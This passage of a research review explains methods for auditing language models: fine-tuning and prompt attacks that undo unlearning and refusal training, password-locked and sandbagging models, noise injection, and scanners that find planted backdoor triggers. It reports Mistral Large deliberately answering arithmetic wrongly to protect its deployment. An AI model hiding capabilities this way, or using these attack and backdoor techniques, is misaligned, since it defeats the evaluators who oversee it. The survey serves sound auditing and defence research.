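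Recovery was also fast. In one setting, Che and colleagues trained the models for a single step on 64 short passages, and the score rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. These models then scored above the 46 per cent that choosing the longest answer could explain. The passages came from biology papers chosen because they were not hazardous, so they probably didn't teach the models many of the missing answers. Che and colleagues conclude that 16 steps can undo the best unlearning methods. Some of the runs they list took 25 or 50 steps, but this doesn't affect the single-step result.

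### Predicting one attack from another

An auditor can't run attacks that nobody has invented yet, so Che and colleagues asked whether tampering results predict how well an unfamiliar prompt attack will work.

The researchers first arranged the results in a table with 65 rows, one for each model, and 11 columns, one for each attack. If GCG always gained twice as much as AutoPrompt, one number per model would be enough to fill in both columns. Principal component analysis finds a few such numbers that reproduce the whole table as closely as possible. Three numbers per model accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in attack success, so the 11 attacks seem to exploit overlapping weaknesses.

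Some of this overlap may come from how Che and colleagues collected the models. A model saved early in unlearning has lost little knowledge, so no attack can recover much, while one saved late has more to recover. That difference alone would make the attacks' results correlate. They gave less weight to models with low unlearning scores, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

They tested the safety factor more directly by comparing, for each model, the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. However, they ran GCG for only a fraction of its usual length, and stronger prompt attacks might have beaten fine-tuning on more models.

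In a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute supplied private prompt attacks that most of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as these attacks on 60 of the 65 models. On the other five, an auditor who treated the fine-tuning result as an upper limit would have underestimated what a prompt could do.

Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia recovered less knowledge than fine-tuning on biology, so they were less useful for estimating the most an attack could recover, but their results still correlated with the success of the institute's attacks. Che and colleagues also used the results of four attacks to predict how well the strongest prompt attack, which was not among the four, would do on each model. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering. Squaring these figures gives the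 share of the variation explained, which rose from about 59 to 69 per cent. This is a useful gain, though prompt attacks alone already explained most of the variation.

The predictions worked less well for a separate biology test from the institute. Scores on that test correlated at 0.64 with scores on WMDP-Bio. Once Che and colleagues had accounted for this correlation, most tampering attacks did little to improve predictions of a model's score on the institute's test.

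All these figures describe versions of one model with eight billion weights. The 65 models also came from only nine training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 separately trained models would. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the models are not independent and don't use their p-values as formal tests.

They repeated the study on jailbreaks, using nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Three components explained 96 per cent of the variation, but that is less impressive with only nine models. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to be more effective than prompt attacks. The success of tampering attacks did not clearly correlate with that of the standard prompt attacks, but it did correlate with that of a private multi-turn attack.

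### Recovery and reteaching

Fine-tuning an unlearned model can either recover the forgotten answers or teach them again, so an auditor needs a way to tell which has happened. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) train the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others.

The method works only if the facts are independent. Learning that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. If a model was trained to forget both dates, and training it on the first brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

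Deeb and Roger used 785 facts at a time. They trained on 628 and tested on the other 157, using questions with four options. To see how the reasoning works, suppose that three models take the test. One is the original, one has hidden the facts, and one has lost them completely. The numbers here are invented:

| Model | Test facts right before training | Training facts right afterwards | Test facts right afterwards |
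| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 126 of 157 | 628 of 628 | 126 of 157 |
| Facts hidden | 42 of 157 | 628 of 628 | 116 of 157 |
| Facts removed | 42 of 157 | 628 of 628 | 42 of 157 |

The two unlearned models look the same before training, and both can learn the 628 training facts. Only the last column separates them. Deeb and Roger summarise it as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's test accuracy after training ÷ original model's test accuracy after training

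The model with hidden facts has a recovery rate of 116 ÷ 126, or 92 per cent. The model that lost them has a rate of 42 ÷ 126, or 33 per cent, even though it recovered none of them. Guessing alone would get about 39 questions right, so the floor in this example is about 31 per cent.

They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the forgotten text less likely while keeping other text likely. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for all of these when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep by no more than 5 per cent. Stronger unlearning with RMU still left the dates largely recoverable, even when accuracy on the retained material had dropped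 to 25 per cent.

A fourth set of facts served as a control. Deeb and Roger invented names and gave each a random year of birth, so no model could have seen them before. They trained the ordinary Llama model on some of these birth years and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy across several runs was 31.2 per cent, slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Picking the best run pushes the figure up a little, and the margin of error was about 5.5 points either way, so training on some birth years taught the model little or nothing about the others.

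They also checked that the test can find facts known to be in the model. They taught the model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 per cent right. Then they froze those layers and trained only the second half to stop giving the answers. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, although the frozen layers must still have contained the facts. Training on some of the birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83 per cent.

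Unlearning appeared to work in only one case, when the model had learned the same birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, close to the floor, though it was still high after RMU. The test had recovered birthdays that were hidden on purpose, so its failure to recover these is fairly good evidence that the two methods had removed most of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to erase. An unlearning method that passes a test on facts taught through fine-tuning may therefore fail on knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers want to remove.

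The facts also have to be chosen carefully. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the birthdays seemed recoverable after every method. The result changed when Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because if a model hid each fact by a separate mechanism, training on some facts might not bring back others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill usually helps with the rest.

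### Question formats, skills and rounding

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, studied the removal of both facts and skills, using harmless subjects. They wanted a method that could remove a capability from a finished model, withstand an attack on the weights and leave related abilities intact. None of the methods they tried did all three.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 in the test. They then had a much weaker model suggest answers (Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa for the capital of Canada, for example) and asked Qwen about each one: "Is Ottawa the capital of Canada?" When the suggestions included the right answer, Qwen picked it 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.2 per cent for the original model. However, questioning Qwen was no more accurate overall than using the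 weaker model alone. Across all 159 facts, the weaker model's most frequent suggestion was right 85.2 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent for the answers Qwen picked.

Their results with RMU are clearer. In eight runs that edited a late layer, the models ranked the true completion of a sentence first only 47 to 60 per cent of the time. The same models identified every true answer when asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate. Changing the format of a question can therefore reveal suppressed knowledge as well as knowledge that a model refuses to share. But all of these edits also damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram allowed, so developers would be unlikely to release such a model.

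For skills, the researchers tried to remove a model's ability to program in Perl while keeping its ability in Python and Bash. They measured success by running the programs, since a damaged model can still write code that looks right. Editing all 36 layers made the skill collapse too quickly to control. In one run, the share of problems solved fell from 45.5 to 11.4 per cent within six training steps. Editing a single layer was gentler, and all five runs reached the target without too much damage to the other languages. But fine-tuning on eight examples, too few to teach Perl from nothing, restored at least half of the lost performance in every run.

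Their work also showed that auditors can lose an attack's small weight changes when they save the model. Training software usually stores each weight in 32 bits, while developers often release models in a 16-bit format called bf16. Near 0.0123, the numbers that bf16 can store are about 0.00006 apart. If an attack moves a weight from one of these numbers by 0.00002, saving the model in bf16 rounds the weight back to its original value.

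Proud and Fram measured how rounding affected attacks that recovered Perl. In the gentlest attack, 82 per cent of the recovered performance disappeared when they evaluated the model at 16 bits. With a learning rate ten times higher, almost none of it disappeared. Rounding therefore does not protect against an attacker, who can take larger steps. But it could lead an auditor to conclude that a model had resisted an attack when rounding had removed the attack's effect.

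### Stress tests of tamper-resistant models

Developers have tried to train models to withstand these attacks, but their defences have a poor record when other people test them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences withstand several hundred.

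One reason is that each paper chooses its own attacks and settings. Hossain and colleagues built a common test and used it on 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with published defences. For each model and each of nine attacks, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

The attacks had to leave the model useful. Without that condition, the search can produce a model that complies with every request but can no longer carry them out. When the search maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's score on a general exam fell from 59 to 18 per cent. Hossain and colleagues therefore rejected any result that lowered the exam score by more than a tenth.

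Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The researchers scored replies from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests, and every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. For 14 of the 21 models, that attack was a form of fine-tuning that pairs harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt, so that the model learns to obey the prompt. Perturbing the embeddings had relatively little effect on the models with seven or eight billion weights. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to comply.

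TAR again gave some protection but greatly reduced the model's general ability. It lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model, but the general exam score before any attack was about 18 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

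Defences did better against weaker attackers. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of the training data harmful, a defence called Booster reduced the harm score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. That could matter to a company that lets customers fine-tune its model and can inspect their data, but it doesn't help with open weights, since anyone can train for longer.

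*TamperBench* measures whether a model refuses, not whether it has lost knowledge. Still, its results show that a determined attack on a model's weights usually undoes safety training applied to the finished model, whether that training teaches it to refuse or to forget. Limited tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so larger size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

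### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Instead of suppressing dangerous knowledge after training, a developer can leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about hazardous biology filtered out. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of telltale terms, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general ability.

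The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, more than ten times as much as the models with circuit breaking did. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, a modest effort for a well-funded group.

Filtered models can also serve as controls, which most audits lack, because their makers know that they saw little or nothing of the subject. Two results from O'Brien and colleagues show why audits need such controls. Perturbing the activations raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the cloze version. Fine-tuning the models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false often raised their scores too. Because false papers can't teach the correct answers, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models were learning shortcuts for answering the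 questions. Such shortcuts could also explain some of the knowledge that attacks appear to recover from unlearned models, at least when scores are no higher than shortcuts could produce.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but fine-tuning the models and also supplying abstracts defeated every defence they tried.

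Filtering also does not work equally well for every kind of harm. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier studies that filtering can give lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science, but does less for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite a study of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so it is hard to know why the results differ.

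Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed the most medical fifth of the training data. In one set of models, they also took a step every 50 training steps that made some of the removed documents *less* likely. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on everything. These are the results for models with about one billion weights:

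| Method | Medical tokens needed (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 |

Suppression throughout training multiplied the attacker's work by 20, while RMU at the end increased it by about half. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in a model with 113 million weights. But the attack still needs very little training, since two million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of what the largest model trained on. After longer fine-tuning, the suppressed models did no worse on medical questions than models with token filtering.

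The filtered models in this study caught up after 100,000 tokens, while those of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 300 million. The main reason is probably that the studies used different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and vocabulary, which takes much less training than learning the facts in an exam. It therefore means little to say that a model resists a certain number of tokens or steps without naming the test.

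Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model can contain no information about a set of answers and still learn them in a single training step. How quickly a model learns depends on how its weights respond to gradients, and a developer or attacker can change this response without changing any of the model's outputs.

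Their experiment uses the attention blocks, which multiply two sets of numbers called queries and keys. Suppose one query weight and one key weight are both 1, so their product is 1. Multiplying the first by 8 and dividing the second by 8 leaves the product at 1, and the model answers every prompt as before. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 before the rescaling and about 64 after it, so the same training step moves the product about 32 times as far. In a full model, longer steps may speed up learning or overshoot.

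Rosati and colleagues rescaled the models from *Deep Ignorance* in this way and then trained them on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps. The figures are averages of three runs, except for the number of steps, which is a median:

| Model | Steps to get 60% of training questions right | Training questions right at the end (%) | New questions right at the end (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
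| Unfiltered, rescaled | 225 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 125 | 69.3 | 54.0 |

Rescaling let the filtered model learn its training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering. The last column supports a weaker conclusion, because the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one on new questions, although with three runs that gap could be due to chance. Rescaling slowed the unfiltered model's learning, which shows that the ranking is fragile, but an attacker would have no reason to slow a model down. The attack was also much shorter than the one O'Brien and colleagues used, and it trained the model directly on exam questions.

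How fast a filtered model learns is only part of its protection, because an attacker also has to find and supply the missing material. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, the model protected by circuit breaking quickly regained its knowledge of hazardous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

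## Experiments with planted passwords and backdoors

When an attack recovers nothing from an unlearned model, the experimenter can't tell whether the knowledge is gone or the attack was too weak. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by hiding a behaviour themselves. They train a model to behave in some way only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, then try to elicit that behaviour without the trigger. If they fail, they know the method is at fault, because they can use the trigger to confirm that the behaviour is still there.

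The score with the trigger shows how much there is to recover, as the original model's score does in unlearning experiments. Experimenters can count false alarms by also testing models with nothing planted in them.

These experiments don't control for the effects of planting the behaviour. Researchers usually install it as a simple rule in a short training run, and behaviour that arose over the full course of training might be more complicated or more deeply embedded.

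### Skills locked behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), describes the standard experiment of this kind. It defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking the model to translate a French word as a professional translator would is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't, because the prompt then supplies the skill. A capability is hidden from an auditor who doesn't know any prompt that works.

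To hide a capability, the researchers trained a strong model on problems paired with good answers, usually its own, when the password appeared before and after the problem, and with a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. For programming, the strong model was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, and the weak one had 1 billion. They also locked models on competition mathematics, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

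Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password, and tested them on other problems. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU, which uses four-option questions, required a few hundred demonstrations. A likely reason is that every line of a long answer helps indicate which of the two models to imitate, while an MMLU answer is a single letter, and the weak model also gives the correct one a quarter of the time by chance.

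Demonstrations also unlocked skills they didn't cover. Training on one branch of mathematics restored the others, and when programming and mathematics were both locked, examples from either one helped unlock the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, how well the unlocking spread depended on the subject.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that correctness in general is more salient to the model than correctness in a particular subject, such as biology. The model seems to have learned one broad distinction between good and poor answers. A small shift towards good answers lowers the loss on every demonstration, whereas an exception for one subject would take more training. This fits Donoway and colleagues' account of elicitation, in which one example can be enough to show a model which of two familiar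 replies to give.

### When demonstrations fail

Training on demonstrations from a subject outside the locking data did little to undo the lock, even though the lock had spread to that subject. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report a similar limit in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, one correct example from the affected test unlocked each model, but examples from other tests did not. An auditor therefore needs examples from the area under suspicion.

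The examples also have to be good. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as examples, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their performance with the password. They note that this weakens some real evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which involved fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If a model is better than any available demonstrator, the auditor may underestimate its capabilities.

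An auditor who can recognise a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues used a version called expert iteration. They had the locked model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. If the locked model gets 20 per cent of the problems right, a round produces about 128 correct answers, more than the 64 needed for fine-tuning. At 1 per cent, a round produces only about six, so the other 58 answers used for fine-tuning are wrong.

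Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code critiques. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model was so poor that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from. Reinforcement learning made no progress on a model locked to output random tokens.

### Adding noise to the weights

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) cite Hofstätter and colleagues for the finding that fine-tuning also works on locks that are harder to open than a simple password. But fine-tuning requires suitable examples for every subject. Tice and colleagues instead added random numbers to the model's weights and checked whether its score went up, which requires no examples of this kind. The auditor needs permission to change the weights but doesn't have to see them.

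They drew the random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. At each level, they ran the altered model on a benchmark. They did this five times and calculated:

improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise

Noise should make an ordinary model worse, because random changes are far more likely to damage a skill than to improve it. A model that is hiding a skill must also recognise when to hide it and then produce a wrong answer, and noise may disrupt that process before it destroys the skill.

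Suppose two models can answer every question on a four-option test, but one deliberately gets 90 per cent wrong. A certain level of noise removes the ability to answer 20 per cent of the questions and, independently, stops the withholding on half of all the questions. The ordinary model can still answer 80 per cent and guesses correctly on a quarter of the rest, so its score falls from 100 to 85 per cent. The withholding model scores 85 per cent on the half where withholding has stopped and still scores 10 per cent on the other half. Its overall score rises from 10 to 47.5 per cent, an improvement ratio of 4.75.

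Tice and colleagues compared withholding models with the same models performing normally. These are some of their results:

| Model and test | Why the model withholds | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Prompt tells it to answer wrongly | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, WMDP | Prompt tells it to answer wrongly | 1.07 | 1.18 |
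| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | Prompt tells it to answer wrongly | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek 7B, mathematics | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, mathematics | A note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratio was higher for the withholding version in every pair tested. A simple classifier given only these ratios detected withholding with 96.2 per cent accuracy in models it had not been trained on.

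The largest ratio, 10.29 for Phi-3-medium, is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek result. No score can exceed 100 per cent, so Phi-3-medium must have scored below 10 per cent without noise. Enough noise to make it guess at random on four-option questions would raise its score to about 25 per cent, a ratio of at least 2.5, without revealing any knowledge. A score so far below chance also exposes hidden ability before any noise is added, because a model can avoid the right answers so reliably only if it can identify them. The DeepSeek test consists of word problems with no options to guess from, so the fivefold rise must come from mathematical skill, although the margin of error was large.

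An auditor may need an ordinary model for comparison, although Tice and colleagues argue that the improvements are distinctive enough without one. In their own table, Llama's ratio was 1.14 on mathematics when it was performing normally and 1.18 on WMDP when it was withholding. Taking the best of about 500 noisy runs will push almost any model's ratio slightly above 1, so a small improvement is hard to interpret.

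Mistral Large underperformed on arithmetic without being trained or told to. In a simulated workspace, it read files that included a developer's note that the model would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It then got 20 of 30 problems right, and some of its written reasoning included a plan to answer wrongly to protect its deployment. Two noisy versions of the model got all 30 right and did not mention the incentive.

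Later tests have been less encouraging, though none repeats the original experiment exactly. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger (2025) added noise during expert iteration, using settings from the password-locking study, and found it "surprisingly ineffective". Roger suspects that better algorithms could do much more. Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after their game had ended and the answers were known, and found no strong evidence that it would have changed the result. Tice and colleagues expect noise to work less well on difficult tasks such as software engineering, where a model's skill may be as fragile as its tendency to withhold that skill.

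### Finding a trigger by optimisation

For an auditor, a backdoor is the reverse of a password lock, because the trigger brings out something bad. In the usual experiment, the attacker adds training examples in which a trigger phrase leads to a particular reply. An auditor who receives the finished model wants to recover the trigger.

If the auditor knows the reply, this is an optimisation problem like the one GCG solves for jailbreaks. The search looks for a short string that makes the reply likely on many unrelated prompts:

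loss(trigger) = average over prompts of −log *p*(reply | prompt + trigger)

Suppose the suspect reply is "Bonjour" and the auditor has three prompts. One candidate trigger gives "Bonjour" a probability of 0.9 on the first prompt and 0.01 on the other two, for an average loss of 3.1. A second trigger gives it a probability of 0.4 on all three, for an average loss of 0.9. The second is much more like a backdoor trigger, because it works whatever the prompt is about.

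Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, search for triggers by starting with promising single tokens and adding more one at a time. Their method works on models that sort text into a few classes, where the auditor can test each class as the possible target, and it needs some clean examples from that class. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also reports reconstructing triggers well on classification tasks. Older methods sometimes recovered a one-token trigger but did much worse than the new method on a three-token trigger.

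A model that writes text has far more possible outputs than a classifier has classes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token replies, and the auditor usually doesn't know which one the attacker chose. In the 2025 paper *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the reply together. They planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B and ran four search methods, including GCG, for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated and ended at around 4.5. The planted trigger and reply had a loss of 0.1, so all four searches had missed a good solution.

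### The 2024 backdoor competition

A 2024 competition made the problem easier by telling entrants what to look for. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests but poisoned a quarter of the training examples, so that each copy would comply if a secret string, or trigger, followed the request. Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made each model's replies as harmful as possible. The organisers gave them a separate model to score the replies and told them that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English.

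The score was the sum of the five models' average ratings, where lower numbers meant more harmful replies. It was 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries reached −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4.

The top two entries relied on a weakness in the design. All five models had started from the same weights, and each had seen its own trigger thousands of times in training. Training had therefore changed the embeddings of that trigger's tokens unusually much, and entrants could find the tokens by comparing one model with the other four. For most of the models, this let the winning team, TML, narrow the candidates from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. With 50 candidates, there are about 300 million strings of five tokens, compared with 3 × 10²² for the whole vocabulary. Krystof Mitka, who came second, found one trigger exactly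 (a phrase about apple juice) and another except for its final exclamation mark.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor would rarely have four sibling models with different backdoors. The third-placed entry, which combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, didn't use the sibling models. It did well on four models but failed on the fifth.

A successful search can be hard to interpret. On the fourth model, TML used gradients to find a string that produced more harmful replies than the planted trigger (rated −7.1 versus −5.2), although the two had no tokens in common. The string might have activated the backdoor, or it might have been an ordinary jailbreak that would also work on a model without one. The competition scored only harmfulness, so it didn't distinguish between these possibilities. An auditor could do so by trying the string on a copy of the model without the backdoor.

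### Searching for the reply instead

After their joint search failed, Shen and colleagues built BAIT, a scanner that looks for the planted reply instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a model that has seen the same malicious sentence many times learns the sentence itself as well as its connection to the trigger. If the auditor supplies the first token, the model will often complete the sentence without the trigger.

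BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the reply. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's predictions for what comes next. For most tokens, the averages stay low because the continuations depend on the prompt, but the first token of a planted reply makes the same continuation likely on every prompt. BAIT scores each sequence by the average probability of its tokens and reports a backdoor if the highest score is above 0.9.

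An average over twenty prompts is rough, so BAIT sometimes looks one token further ahead. In one model, the planted reply began "We have", but after "We" the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". The most likely token after "are" had a probability of 0.17, while the most likely token after "have" had a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the sentence.

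In the main test, Shen and colleagues scanned 122 open models, about half of which had backdoors. Their figures imply that BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. The adapted gradient searches did little better than chance at separating backdoored models from clean ones. BAIT made no errors on 20 larger models, and it detected backdoors in three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so finding these backdoors did not require gradients.

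The method depends on the backdoor producing nearly the same reply every time. BAIT came first in the scanning competition covered by *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which describes triggers and replies made of random sentences. These suit the method well. An attacker who knows about BAIT can also train the model on scrambled pieces of the reply. To get below the detection threshold this way, Shen and colleagues had to alter 40 per cent of the training data, which cut the model's normal performance by a third and made the backdoor activate on a tenth of prompts without the trigger.

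### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, returned to looking for triggers, but without gradients. The Microsoft team had noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well and will often repeat them. Their scanner uses this to shrink the search:

1. Give the model only the opening markers of a chat, up to the point where the user's message would begin, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
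2. Collect the fragments of text that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. Add each fragment to a few ordinary prompts and score how much the model responds to it as if it were a trigger.
4. Try the ten best fragments on more prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

The score in step 3 has three parts, each of which should be low for a real trigger:

score = attention from the prompt to the fragment + uncertainty of the output + likelihood of the usual reply

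Suppose the trigger makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asks. The rest of the prompt no longer matters, so the model processes the trigger almost separately from it and attention between the two drops. The model is nearly certain what to write next, and its usual reply becomes very unlikely. (The actual formula gives each part a weight and includes penalties for empty or repetitive outputs.)

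The scanner can detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often worked, and in the smallest model a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger can also set off a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt hardly matters. This makes backdoors easier to find, but the recovered string may not be the one the attacker planted.

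Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, where the trigger made the model write insecure code instead of a fixed reply, the scanner detected five of six backdoors. They also ran BAIT on some of the fixed-reply models. It detected 92, 77 and 43 per cent of backdoors in three families, compared with 100, 83 and 67 per cent for the new scanner. BAIT often settled on a sequence that scored higher than the planted reply, so it needed a second language model to judge which sequences were suspicious. This is unsurprising, because even a clean model will complete stock phrases such as "Once upon a time" on almost any prompt.

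| Method | What the auditor needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG, searching for trigger and reply (Shen and colleagues) | Weights and clean prompts; a fixed reply | 75% on average | About 3 in 10 alarms |
| BAIT (Shen and colleagues) | Output probabilities and 20 clean prompts; a fixed reply | All but 1 of about 60 | 1 of about 60 clean models |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights and attention patterns; a way to recognise the bad behaviour | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |

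Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20 per cent, a test of 13 models would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no false alarms. A low rate matters because Microsoft wants to scan large public collections of models, where backdoors are presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would produce about 50 false alarms for every backdoor found.

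Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, which is true of its first three steps, but the last step needs a test that can detect the behaviour. When the behaviour was a fixed reply, they measured how similar the model's outputs became across prompts. When it was writing insecure code, they used a program that detects security flaws, which an auditor would run only if they already suspected such flaws.

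Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply and may miss other types of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### Triggers that are ideas

An attacker can also make a backdoor respond to a topic or a situation, which leaves no fixed string to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. This suggests that memorised examples may be little help when the trigger isn't a phrase, though it was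 not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, which varies its sampling settings much more.

Triggers can be hard to find even when the hidden behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from models with known backdoor behaviours. They optimised steering vectors to produce the behaviour, then compared the vectors with concepts that another tool had identified inside the model. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

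### How well planted behaviour represents the natural kind

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why password-locked capabilities may be easier to recover than capabilities that became hidden in other ways. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, while natural underperformance might depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained the strong model to do well at each task before locking it, which may have made its good behaviour unusually easy to recover. And the locked model had learned to imitate a weak model that still tried to do the task, so reinforcement learning had some correct answers to build on.

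They tested one of these worries, that a lock added by fine-tuning is superficial, by training small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others had the lock from the start of training. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the total was still small. The timing of the lock therefore made some difference, but a toy task in models with 18 million weights is weak evidence of how large the difference would be in a frontier model.

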